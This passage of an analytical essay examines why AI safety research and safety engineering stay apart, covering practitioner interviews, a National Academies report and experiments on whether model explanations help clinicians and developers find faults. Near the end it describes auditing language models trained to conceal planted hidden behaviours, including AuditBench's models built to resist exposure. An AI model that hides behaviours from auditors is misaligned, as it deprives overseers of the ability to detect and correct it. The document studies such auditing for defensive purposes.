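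Neither this study nor Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review measures the gap between AI safety research and safety engineering. None of the 12 conferences is a safety-engineering venue, so engineers who publish only in that field's journals do not appear in the network. The study is still relevant to the engineers' complaint that research on interpretability and bias has little to do with system safety. Interpretability and bias are two literatures whose authors tend to work separately, and a fair criticism of one may not apply to the other.

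To adapt the method, someone would need to add papers from safety-engineering venues and label each author by training or employer, so that the labels did not depend on the papers under study. They should count citations as well as co-authorship. Roytburg and Miller avoided citations because citation data are noisy and they wanted to measure active collaboration. Influence matters more for safety engineering, because an engineer can use a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs without meeting the person who invented it.

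### Thirty practitioners and two unfamiliar methods

Interviews can show how people on one side respond to the other side's methods. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 people at six companies, held between June and August 2022. All worked on the "social and ethical risks" of machine learning, such as unequal treatment of different groups, and none had expertise in safety engineering. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and only two were engineers. They were closer in background and subject to fairness researchers than to people who study the internals of models.

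The interviews usually lasted an hour. In the first half, the interviewees described how they already assessed risks. The interviewer then introduced FMEA with the example of a car tyre and STPA with the example of a new surgical technique, alternating which method came first from one interview to the next. She spent about five minutes explaining each method and ten minutes discussing it. The interviewees then talked through how they might apply each method to a system they had assessed before.

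In FMEA as she presented it, analysts give each way a part can fail three scores from 1 to 10, for how severe the effect would be, how likely the failure is, and how likely they are to detect it. They multiply the scores to get a *risk priority number* and address the failures with the highest numbers first. (The product makes sense only if failures that are harder to detect get higher detection scores.) In the hospital example, a stale laboratory result might score 8 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 5 for difficulty of detection, which gives 120.

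The interviewees agreed strongly that their work lacked structure and that both methods would provide it. They said they usually read, brainstormed about worst cases and ran tests that they designed from scratch for each project. Several liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what they could lose. The interviewees also had little trouble treating bias as a failure. One analyst proposed as a failure mode that a chatbot gives worse answers to people from poorer postal districts. This supports the earlier point that the engineers' methods can be applied to harms other than physical injury.

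Some of their doubts concerned the technology. FMEA begins with a list of what each part does, and one researcher said this does not work inside a large model, because its functions are spread across the network and have no clear boundaries. Another had found it very difficult to get machine-learning teams to describe their whole system in writing, which STPA requires. A third doubted that anyone could assign probabilities to social harms, since nobody knew whether a given harm was 10% or 90% likely. Many asked how either method would work for a language model with no defined use, the same problem that led Dobbe to call safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron.

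Other obstacles were organisational. Companies reward research teams for publishing papers and product teams for launching products, so both see a long risk assessment as a delay. At some companies, ethical review was optional. People who found a risk often lacked the authority to have it fixed. One product manager said the methods were so far from the company's engineering culture that it would need to hire "an entirely new type of person". The interviewees already knew something like FMEA, but found STPA unfamiliar and wanted concrete evidence that it worked before they invested in it.

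The complaints deserve more weight than the praise. The interviewees knew their employers well, but they had known the methods for only a few minutes, and it is easy to tell a researcher that a framework looks useful. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that they collected first impressions, yet they conclude that such frameworks are "necessary", which ten minutes of discussion cannot establish. Four of the seven authors worked at Google, and they recruited through their own contacts and the interviewees' recommendations. Two of the seven, Smart and Kroll, later wrote *Unsafe at any AUC*, so the two works are not independent.

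Rismani and colleagues summarise an earlier set of eight interviews by Martelaro and colleagues, who concluded, less hopefully, that existing hazard-analysis tools cannot readily support machine learning. They still thought developers needed some framework of this kind. Martelaro and colleagues reported similar organisational obstacles: a lack of incentives, the pace of the industry and a tendency to underestimate the work involved.

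Rismani and colleagues add that neither method can determine whether a product is good for society. Their example is software that guesses people's gender. A hazard analysis might make it slightly safer, but would not address the objection that nobody should automate such a judgement. An analyst could in principle list the classification itself as a loss, and would then find that the only way to prevent it is not to build the product. But somebody has to decide that it is a loss, and STPA includes no guidance on how to do so.

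Rismani and colleagues did not show interpretability tools or bias tests to safety engineers, so their interviews leave it unclear whether engineers who dismiss such research have tried it and found it useless or have never seen it.

### The National Academies committee

The most substantial statement about the gap with safety engineering is a report that the National Academies released on 22 October 2025. They asked a committee to study how far people can trust machine learning, especially very large models, in safety-critical systems, and to identify the research needed. The committee could offer findings and conclusions, but not recommendations. The report describes what was known at the end of 2024.

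Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, recommended a grant of $309,441 for the study under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. The committee nevertheless limited itself to physical harm from systems such as cars, robots and the power grid, and expressly excluded chatbots, so the study did not focus on existential risk.

Ten committee members stayed until the work was finished. The National Academies list them as working at universities, IBM and Microsoft, and none at a regulator or at a manufacturer of aircraft, cars or medical devices. Dietterich was one of the ten, so his arguments about training data and rare failures are not independent support for the committee's. The 15 people who briefed the committee were a more varied group. They included Phil Koopman and Missy Cummings, who work on the safety of automated vehicles, a researcher from the car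 supplier Bosch, Jared Kaplan of the AI company Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy itself.

The committee's first finding is that the machine-learning and safety-engineering communities have "different methods, standards, and cultures", which they must reconcile. It also reports "minimal interaction" between them but gives no count, so this is an informed judgement. The committee criticises both communities. It thinks machine-learning researchers appear ready to enter safety-critical fields without examining all the risks, and it describes the safety community as sceptical of using AI models at all. That scepticism is about putting a model into a reactor or an aircraft, so someone who shares it could still value research on models, and might even want more of it.

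The committee illustrates the gap by comparing the 97% accuracy of a leading image classifier on ImageNet, a test in which a model names the object in a photograph, with an expected error rate of 10⁻⁹, or 99.9999999% correct. These figures aren't directly comparable because, as with the self-driving car's camera, the first is measured per image and the second is normally a rate per hour of operation. The committee is surely right that current models are far too unreliable to carry such a system alone, but its comparison doesn't show how far they fall short.

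More useful is its account of what a model needs in order to fit into a safety-critical system. It names four qualities, which are easiest to see in the dosing tool:

- *Uncertainty quantification* means that the model gives an estimate of its uncertainty with each output. When the uncertainty is low, the hospital can rely on high accuracy. When it is high, something else has to take over, such as a doctor who sets the dose.
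- *Traceability and explanation* means that after a wrong dose, engineers can trace the cause to the training data or to use of the tool outside its intended conditions.
- *Competence modelling* means detecting inputs that lie outside what the model has learned, such as a patient with a disease that the training data did not include.
- *Robustness* means staying accurate under a known range of disturbances, such as a noisy blood-pressure reading.

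The committee says that safety standards demand interpretable, traceable, accurate and robust components, and that machine learning researchers are actively working on these areas. All four are properties of the model, and academic AI safety researchers study each of them. The committee objects that researchers have concentrated almost entirely on how components perform in isolation. It wants safety-engineering methods to prevail, and it is still asking for more research on models, though with different aims. Its position is hard to reconcile with the view that such research does nothing for system safety.

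It does not vindicate existing research, though. The committee wants low uncertainty to guarantee high accuracy, but the guarantees for current uncertainty estimates hold only when conditions in use match those in the data. The committee also treats explanation as a way for engineers to find the cause of an error, so its support does not extend to explanations on a nurse's screen, which serve a different purpose.

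Bias is not among the four qualities. The committee places fairness outside its scope, along with privacy and economic inequality, though it says these concerns deserve urgent attention. But its definition still covers bias that causes physical harm, as would happen if the dosing tool recommended too little for women and a woman died. A safety engineer who kept strictly to that definition would still have reason to compare the tool's errors between groups.

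### The research agenda

The National Academies committee lists ten research gaps, only a few of which concern the whole system in use. Most concern the model or its data, including how to specify what data to collect, how to stop a model from relying on coincidences, how to express uncertainty about complicated predictions, and how to prove that a network has a desired property.

Its proposal for new benchmarks shows most clearly how the two kinds of expertise could fit together. A conventional benchmark reports a model's average accuracy on a fixed set of examples. The committee wants data sets that divide a task into scenarios and state how much harm an error could do in each one. Researchers would then try to keep the risk below a set limit for a whole range of possible mixtures of scenarios. In a simple version, the risk is:

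risk = sum over scenarios of P(scenario) × P(error in that scenario) × harm from the error

Suppose the dosing model errs for 1% of routine patients and 10% of kidney patients, and doctors rate an error as 1 unit of harm for a routine patient and 5 units for a kidney patient. The hospital will accept a risk of at most 0.05 units per patient.

| Ward | Kidney patients | Average error rate | Risk per patient |
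|---|---|---|---|
| General | 5% | 1.45% | 0.0345 |
| Specialist | 30% | 3.7% | 0.157 |

The same model is acceptable on the general ward but exceeds the limit threefold on the specialist ward. Its average error rate is about two and a half times as high on the specialist ward, but the risk is more than four times as high because the extra errors occur where they do the most harm. A benchmark that drew its patients from the general ward would show 98.55% accuracy and miss the higher risk on the specialist ward.

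Such a benchmark would need model researchers to measure the error rates, and engineers and doctors to say which scenarios matter and how bad an error would be in each. People could dispute the harm scores, and developers could still tune a model to the published scenarios. Even so, engineers could use the results directly in a hazard analysis, which they cannot do with an average score. The committee says that few public data sets exist for safety-critical applications, and that they cover very few of those applications.

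In its agenda, the committee describes interpretability's explanations as debuggers for data, because they can reveal that a model relies on something irrelevant. For example, the dosing model might have learned to recommend higher doses when a patient's results came from a particular laboratory machine, because the intensive care unit happened to use that machine. An engineer who discovered this could collect data in which use of the machine isn't tied to intensive care. The committee adds that current methods take too much labour, and asks for ones that work at a larger scale.

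The committee is pessimistic about formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a network behaves as required over a range of inputs. Researchers test the leading methods on small images and modest networks, and the committee judges them orders of magnitude short of what the best perception models would require. It sees no feasible way to extend them to large language models. Even where the methods work, they usually prove only that a model tolerates small changes to an image's pixels. Changes in the weather are a more common problem for cars, and researchers often cannot describe them as simple pixel changes.

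The agenda also distinguishes *learner-centric* evaluation, which assesses a model and the algorithm that produced it, from *application-centric* evaluation, which assesses the complete system where people will use it. The committee thinks both need work, but that the gap is larger for application-centric evaluation. It found little research or established practice on evaluating systems during integration, deployment or later operation. This supports the engineers' claim that researchers mostly measure the wrong things, or at least stop measuring too early. The finding is also expert judgement, but it is easier to check because anyone can search for such studies.

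The committee acknowledges that human operators can both cause and prevent harm, but says the subject is outside the scope of its study. Leveson and Dobbe would regard this as a serious omission. On the hospital ward, a dosing model with all four qualities could still contribute to a death if its warnings arrive so often that nurses and other staff stop reading them. The committee's agenda would produce a better component, but engineers would still have to find out how people use it.

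### Possible causes of the gap

People who describe the gap tend to blame several causes at once. These are worth separating because each calls for a different remedy and the evidence for them varies.

*Publication incentives* have the most direct support. Rismani and colleagues' interviewees described them from their own work, but they worked at companies, and university researchers may face different pressures. The National Academies committee adds that machine-learning culture favours solutions that work across many environments. In safety engineering, a result is useful when it applies to a particular system in stated conditions. An engineer needs a careful study of one hospital's pump, but a machine-learning reviewer may consider it too narrow. Even Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who wanted to bring the fields closer together, excluded papers tied to one application.

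Benchmarks reinforce those incentives, because a standard data set makes a paper easier to write and judge. The committee credits ImageNet with spurring researchers to develop modern image recognition. If it is right about the influence of data sets, good ones for infusion pumps or railway signals should attract researchers who now have no convenient way to work on such systems. An inexpensive test would be to publish a few and see who uses them.

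Differences in vocabulary cause friction. One product manager told Rismani and colleagues that sociologists think in terms of harm and engineers in terms of failure, and interviewees said that the lack of shared definitions slowed their work. But the interviewees also learned the outline of two unfamiliar methods in a few minutes and came up with sensible failure modes. If people can learn the terms that quickly when someone explains them, vocabulary is unlikely to be what keeps the communities apart. It matters more once they start working together, because people can believe they agree while using a word like "assurance" to mean different things.

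Standards mainly affect engineers. The established rules for safety-critical software assume a written specification, which learned models usually lack. The committee reports that many current standards do not directly address machine learning, and that some forbid certain uses of it. An engineer who must follow such a standard has little use for even a good paper on neural networks, because the certifying body cannot accept the result as evidence. Some of engineers' apparent scepticism about the research may therefore reflect these rules, and could fade as standards bodies revise them.

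*Disagreement over which risks matter* would remain even with better data sets or definitions. Roytburg and Miller describe two arguments that divide safety and ethics researchers. One is that attention to speculative catastrophes diverts money and talent from people whom AI is harming now. The other is that ethicists' recommendations, such as calls for justice, are often too vague for a developer to implement. They offer these as likely reasons for the divide, but did not test whether either argument affects whom people work with. Safety engineers could make versions of both. The committee excluded everything except physical harm, which shows one way such a disagreement shapes research. People who disagree about risks can still cooperate. Open Philanthropy funded a study of cars and robots through a programme on advanced AI, and STPA begins by requiring people with different concerns to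 agree on a list of losses.

The committee cites a precedent for closing such a gap. Around 2000, computing and the engineering of physical systems were also largely separate subjects. US agencies then began to fund research on "cyber-physical systems", in which software controls machinery, and the committee credits these programmes with a profound effect on transport, health care and manufacturing. It wants a similar effort for AI in physical systems. If funding and shared projects joined those fields, incentives probably matter more today than vocabulary. But the committee does not compare this outcome with what would have happened without the funding, and the fields may have merged mainly because manufacturers were already putting computers into their products.

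## Experiments on whether interpretability improves safety decisions

The National Academies committee wants engineers to be able to trace a model's errors to their cause, and interpretability researchers are trying to build tools for this. Many safety engineers doubt that the tools are good enough to rely on. Researchers have tested them by showing explanations to doctors, and by planting faults in models and checking whether people can find them. Doctors have gained little from reading explanations while they work. Tools for developers have helped somewhat more, mostly when the developer already suspected a problem.

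### What engineers doubt and what they demand

An explanation of a model covers only what the model did with its inputs. Suppose the nurse's screen correctly lists the two laboratory values that raised the recommended dose. She still would not know if one of the values was from yesterday, or if a colleague had already raised the dose by hand. A hazard analysis would look for such possibilities.

The explanation may also be wrong. Most explanations of neural networks are *post hoc*, meaning a separate method produces them after training, often by approximating the network. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, describe three ways an explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still mislead people. It may not capture what causes the output. Several quite different explanations may fit equally well. A small change in the input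 may also produce a very different explanation.

Short explanations have to leave things out, and they can easily omit the rare cases in which people come to harm. This is the main safety argument in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wei, Nair and colleagues, 2022) for preferring simple models to explanations of complicated ones. An explanation can make an unusual patient's case look harmless while the model does something disastrous.

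Explanations can also shift responsibility to the user. A hospital that relies on nurses to spot bad advice by reading the explanations may blame them when they miss it. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to let clinicians review a model's reasoning. That makes their review part of the protection against bad advice.

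Safety engineers have traditionally demanded more understanding of critical components than interpretability researchers can offer, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby treat AI components as black boxes. They describe three strategies for dependable systems: avoiding faults, tolerating them, and limiting the damage when the system fails. Avoiding faults is the main strategy for critical computer-controlled systems, but it depends on understanding the components. For machine learning, they rely instead on tolerating faults, as engineers did earlier with bought-in software "of uncertain pedigree". They still list explanations among the ways to reduce the trust placed in AI perception.

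Some safety engineers are more positive. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, conclude that explanations are valuable evidence for safety but cannot establish it alone. Even when there is no specification to check a learned model against, an explanation can show which factors the model relies on, and clinicians can check whether those factors make medical sense. The paper's worked example is a tool that advises when to take patients off a ventilator. The example shows where explanations could fit into safety engineers' work, but it cannot show whether they improve decisions.

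### Asking what an explanation is for

Francis Rhys Ward, whose 2020 post described the two research communities, developed a more systematic approach with Ibrahim Habli at York. They wrote an argument pattern, a reusable outline with blanks for each project's details. The developer first asks why the project needs interpretability. In *Interpretability requirements*, Ward contrasts a project that must explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons with one in which no accident is acceptable, so people need to predict the model's behaviour beforehand.

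The developer then fills in a claim of the form "this model is sufficiently interpretable in this context" and supports it by showing that the method, context and format are right. The context covers the time, the setting and the audience. For the dosing tool, three people might need three different things:

| | Nurse at the bedside | Developer before release | Investigator after a death |
|---|---|---|---|
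| Purpose | Decide whether to accept a dose | Find weaknesses in the data or the model | Find out why the tool gave a harmful dose |
| What needs explaining | One recommendation | The model's behaviour across many patients | One past recommendation |
| When | Before she sets the pump | During training and testing | After the event, from stored records |
| Possible format | One line on the screen | Charts and statistics | A list of inputs that would have changed the dose |

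An explanation that works for one person may be useless to another. A chart of a model's behaviour across 10,000 patients doesn't help a nurse on a night shift, and a developer learns little about the model as a whole from a one-line explanation.

Ward and Habli ask for evidence that an explanation satisfies its audience, is relevant, and is faithful to how the model works. They require faithfulness because a convincing explanation can be false. This is a stricter test than asking users whether they like an explanation.

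Ward and Habli's example is a DeepMind system for diagnosing eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and another turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Doctors can inspect the map, which resembles a step in their own reasoning, even though nobody has interpreted either network. Ward and Habli consider this two-step explanation faithful by definition because it describes how the system works.

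That is true of the structure, but both steps remain opaque. If the first network leaves a lesion off the map, the doctor has to notice the omission by comparing the map with the scan. If the second network misreads a correct map, the map does not show why. The design adds a point where a person can check the system's work, which is a familiar idea in safety engineering. Ward and Habli did not measure whether doctors catch more errors this way, and they say practitioners still need to evaluate the pattern.

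The pattern treats interpretability as a means to safety. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) extends the same style of argument to ethical goals, including explainability. A patient may deserve to know why a hospital refused her treatment even if the explanation prevents no harm. So an experiment that finds no safety benefit from explanations does not settle whether a hospital should provide them.

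### Explanations shown to clinicians

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the randomised experiment that most directly tests whether explanations protect patients. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states were given written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

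Each participant first assessed two patients without AI, and then six with a model's predictions. The researchers used a standard model for three of the six and a deliberately biased one for the other three. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw an explanation, a heatmap showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

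Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. With AI, their accuracy changed by the following number of percentage points (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the confidence interval runs from 2.7 points less accurate to 7.2 points more accurate. The heatmaps may therefore have prevented anywhere from none to more than half of the accuracy loss caused by the model. Even a 7.2-point gain would leave the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

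The heatmaps in this experiment showed evidence of the model's fault, but the clinicians did not make good use of it. Malcom and Smith report that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of patients over 80. Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. An explanation can therefore fail as a safeguard because clinicians don't understand it, even if it is faithful to the model, as engineers usually fear it won't be.

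The figures also allow a rough estimate of how much bias a hospital could tolerate. Suppose a tool behaves like the biased model for a share *q* of patients and like the standard model for the rest. Without heatmaps, its average effect on accuracy is:

2.9 × (1 − *q*) − 11.3 × *q*

This falls to zero when *q* is about 20%, or about 33% with heatmaps. The difference is uncertain because the experiment could not establish that heatmaps helped. On either figure, the hospital needs to test the model to find out how often the tool is biased before deciding whether to use it. The calculation also treats all diagnostic errors as equally harmful, which a real hazard analysis would not do.

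Two experiments by a group at Imperial College London more closely resemble the dosing tool case. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Each doctor handled 16 cases. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, what other doctors had prescribed, or an AI recommendation with or without a list of the factors that had most influenced it.

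AI advice moved the doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour without an explanation and 85 ml with one. The average shift for the blood-pressure drug was the same in both conditions. Doctors who called the explanations useful did not follow the explained advice more or less closely than the others. Some doctors complained that the listed factors made no physiological sense.

This experiment measured influence on prescriptions, because nobody knows the correct dose for such patients. If the explanations had changed prescriptions more, patients would have benefited only when the advice was good. The explanations were also very simple, as Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge.

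*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tested how doctors respond to unsafe AI advice. Nineteen intensive-care doctors treated a mannequin in a simulated ward, chose a dose, and then saw a fictional AI recommendation beside four kinds of explanation. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked. The doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations against 704 for safe advice. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation. Fixations on each kind of explanation rose only from 75 to 94, and the experiment was too small to tell whether that rise was real.

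The doctors seem to have resisted the unsafe advice about the blood-pressure drug, since their final doses were much further from it than from the safe advice. Their gaze gives no evidence that the explanations were the reason. They may have relied on the patient's chart and their own training, and a hospital introducing such a tool would also want to protect both.

The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarises an experiment with a similar result. Thirty-five neurosurgeons reading brain scans were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps, but the gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. The experiment was one of only eight studies, or 15.7% of those included, that the review rated as having a low risk of bias. In another of the eight, 118 non-experts preferred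 *counterfactual* explanations, which show how an image would have to differ for the model to change its answer. They reported better understanding and more trust, but Nagendran and colleagues give good reason not to take such reports as evidence of better decisions.

A useful control is to give clinicians false explanations without telling them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes doing this in ten cases by shuffling the factors in the explanations and their contributions. If doctors do as well with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the content of the explanations isn't helping them. Ten cases are too few to be conclusive, but larger trials could easily adopt the design.

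The models in the earlier experiments are now old. A more accurate model would give bad advice less often, but it would not make a doctor better at noticing bad advice, and might make her less watchful. These experiments tested heatmaps, lists of factors and similar displays, so they are weak evidence about explanations in conversation, where a doctor can question a language model about its advice. Those could work differently.

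### Faults that nobody suspects

A developer has more time than a doctor and can examine many explanations at once, so she might notice a *spurious correlation*, a pattern in the training data that predicts the answer but has no real connection with it. Researchers had already found medical models that relied on such correlations, including one that detected hip fractures partly from the type of scanner.

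In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately added spurious signals to X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs to test whether explanations would help detect them. In one case, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, then trained a model to estimate bone age. The other signals were a striped pattern and a blurred background.

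To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they took images that lacked the tag and that the model had placed in some other age group, and then added the tag:

spurious score = images that move to the tagged group ÷ images tested

A model that scored above 0.85 counted as faulty, and one that scored below 0.1 for every planted signal counted as normal. The researchers then compared explanations of the faulty models with those of the normal models, using three kinds of explanation: heatmaps of the input, measures of how much the model depends on a user-specified concept, and lists of the training examples that most influenced an answer.

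When the researchers knew what to look for, heatmaps and concept measures could reveal the tag and the stripes, but they were less effective for the blur. Heatmaps also raised false alarms by suggesting that normal models relied on the planted signal. When the researchers looked only at ordinary images without the signal, as a developer who suspected nothing would do, none of the methods conclusively distinguished a faulty model from a normal one. The heatmaps' failure is unsurprising, because a heatmap cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image.

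Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for deployment. None of the explanations helped participants detect the faulty models if they had not been warned about possible spurious signals. Among those who had been warned, only the concept measure helped, and only when the signal was visible.

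*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges the general conclusion. It proposes a measure for directly comparing different kinds of explanation when the fault is unknown, and argues that some of them may be effective. The disagreement is partly about what counts as detection, because a statistical measure may pick up a difference between explanations that a developer would never notice. If so, software that searches explanations automatically could do better than the 200 participants did.

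Safety engineers could supply the prior suspicions that model researchers need. STPA requires analysts to ask how a wrong recommendation could arise, and their answers might include the laboratory machine, the patient's age or the ward that ordered the test. Researchers could then test the dosing model for each one. None of these experiments combined STPA with such tests.

But it would not always require interpretability. A developer who suspects the hospital tag can add it to some images and count how many answers change, which is how Adebayo and colleagues confirmed the faults. Concept measures should be more useful when the suspected feature, such as the condition of an elderly patient's bones, is hard to add or remove. To justify the extra work, researchers need to show that an interpretability tool finds something a simple test of inputs and outputs misses.

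### Models simple enough to search

Another option is to avoid the need for post hoc explanations by using a model that people can understand directly. Wei and colleagues show how this can help with rare cases. They compare a new model *f* with a reference model *f₀* that people already consider safe, such as an established medical scoring system, and search for the input on which the two differ most:

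maximum deviation = max over *x* in *C* of *D*(*f*(*x*), *f₀*(*x*))

Here *D* measures the difference between two outputs, and *C* is the set of all inputs the model could receive, including improbable ones such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. The search therefore finds the worst case even when it is so rare that an average error rate would hide it.

With decision trees, the search is exact and fast. A decision tree sorts patients into groups by simple conditions and gives each group one answer. A computer only has to compare the groups that overlap. Suppose the hospital's existing protocol gives a dose of 10 units when blood pressure is low and 2 units otherwise. A new tree gives 12 units to anyone under 40 kilograms. For heavier patients, it gives 9 units when blood pressure is low and 3 otherwise. There are four possible combinations:

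| Patient | New model | Protocol | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 kg, low blood pressure | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Under 40 kg, adequate blood pressure | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| 40 kg or more, low blood pressure | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 40 kg or more, adequate blood pressure | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The search immediately finds that the new model gives six times the usual dose to patients with low body weight and adequate blood pressure. It would find this even if the test data contained no such patients.

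A large difference is a reason to investigate but does not prove that the new model is wrong. The method also depends on the reference being safe. Wei and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer updating an approved medical device could use the approved version as the reference and show that the new version never departs far from it.

The exact search works for decision trees and for models that add up the separate effects of each input. For large collections of trees, which people cannot readily interpret, it is still possible to compute useful limits on the deviation. Wei and colleagues leave methods tailored to neural networks for future work. A hospital choosing a dosing tool may be able to gain these advantages by using a simple model, but a carmaker probably cannot do the same for a system that has to recognise pedestrians.

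### The dispute over reverse-engineering models

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network by finding the internal parts responsible for what it does. It comes closest to the understanding that classical assurance requires. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that it probably will not succeed and deserves fewer resources.

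Their theoretical argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must omit most of what an advanced model has learned, including the unusual cases in which safety is often at stake. The model's parameters take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If so short a description captured what the model does, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. They add that scientists do not forecast the weather by following individual molecules.

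They also point to the field's record:

- Heatmap methods produced convincing images, but in tests reported in 2020 some of the images barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed in 2021 to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished with a different data set.
- A 2023 DeepMind study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla took months to find components involved in one task. They worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.
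- *Sparse autoencoders*, which re-express a network's internal activity as a small number of active features that researchers hope to interpret, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Google DeepMind gave them lower priority in March 2025.

The last result is the most relevant to safety decisions because it compares a tool with an alternative on a job that a developer might want done. It is evidence against using sparse autoencoders to screen requests. It is weaker evidence about using them to search for unknown faults, because a developer who is screening requests already knows what to look for.

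Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the opposite view in an April 2025 essay. He called for more work on mechanistic interpretability and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that an MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active but does not trace a thought neuron by neuron. They think the comparison supports studying larger patterns.

The compression argument is a persuasive reason to doubt that a person could ever read a complete explanation of a model, but many safety questions can be answered with much less. To find out whether the dosing model uses the laboratory machine as a shortcut, a developer only has to learn how the model uses one input, and can leave the other terabytes unexplained. A person also doesn't have to follow every step of an analysis, since a computer can search for a worst case and report only what it finds.

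Hendrycks and Hiscott favour one kind of research on models' internals, *representation engineering*, which finds and alters patterns of activity across many neurons. They report using it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack. Hendrycks helped to develop this approach, so he has a stake in the comparison. Representation engineering counts as interpretability in the broad sense, because it examines a model's internals to learn about its behaviour. The article therefore gives little support to a safety engineer who thinks all such research is irrelevant, but it does support Bloomfield and Rushby's decision to build systems that do not depend on a full understanding of the model.

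### Hidden behaviours and the decision to release a model

Developers of general-purpose language models have a harder search, because a model may have a tendency that ordinary tests do not reveal. One way to measure interpretability tools is to train a model to behave badly in a particular way, hide this from investigators, and see whether they can find the behavior. Anthropic ran a test of this kind in 2025, in which teams searched a model for a planted objective.

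*AuditBench* (2026) makes such exercises repeatable. It contains 56 models, covering 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of instilling them and two levels of training that makes them harder to expose. The investigator is an AI agent that questions a model over several turns and tries to identify its hidden behaviour. Researchers can give the agent different tools. *Black-box* tools vary the questions or how the model produces its answers, and some use a second model to generate more varied questions. *White-box* tools, including sparse autoencoders, inspect or alter the model's internals.

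This design tests whether a simpler method would work as well, which researchers did not check in many earlier demonstrations. If an agent identifies more behaviours with white-box tools than with black-box tools, the difference measures how much access to the model's internals helps. If it does no better, a developer has little reason to use white-box tools for this purpose.

A benchmark of this kind can also make a clean audit informative. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a harmful hidden tendency, and that its audit finds 60% of such tendencies and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining probability is:

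(0.10 × 0.40) ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) = 4.3%

If an audit that detects 90% of tendencies finds nothing, the probability that the model has one falls to 1.1%. Without a known detection rate, a negative result is hard to interpret. The calculation assumes that accidental tendencies are as easy to find as ones researchers planted, which nobody can be sure of. Even a reliable audit would not show whether a tendency leads to harm, because that depends on what the model can do and who acts on its outputs.

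Finding a hidden behaviour in an experiment also doesn't show that interpretability would change a decision to release a model. Developers publish system cards, which describe a model and the tests it underwent before release. A system card that describes an interpretability analysis shows that somebody carried one out. To show that the analysis affected the release, the developer would also have to state what it had planned to do beforehand, what the analysis found that other tests had missed, and what the developer changed as a result. It could commit itself further by stating in advance which findings would delay the release. The participants who rated the dog-breed classifier for Adebayo and colleagues came closer to making a release decision than anyone in the clinical experiments, and the explanations mostly didn't help them.

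The experiments support using interpretability for decisions that developers and engineers make before a model reaches its users. It can help them check whether a model relies on a feature they already suspect, and decide whether to collect better data. When a simple model is accurate enough, it can also show them which patients need a limit or a second check. The experiments give a hospital much weaker grounds for using an explanation as the safeguard itself. If its hazard analysis assumes that nurses will reject a dangerous dose because the screen explains the recommendation, the hospital should test that assumption with its own nurses and deliberately wrong dose recommendations. Until then, setting a maximum rate on the pump is safer.

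## Audits of biased systems and what they mean for safety

The biased models in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment made clinicians less accurate, so bias can make medical decisions worse. Many safety engineers still leave the subject to others. Audits, in which researchers test an existing system for differences between groups, partly support this choice, but they have also found differences that are physical hazards by the engineers' own definition.

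### Why engineers leave bias out

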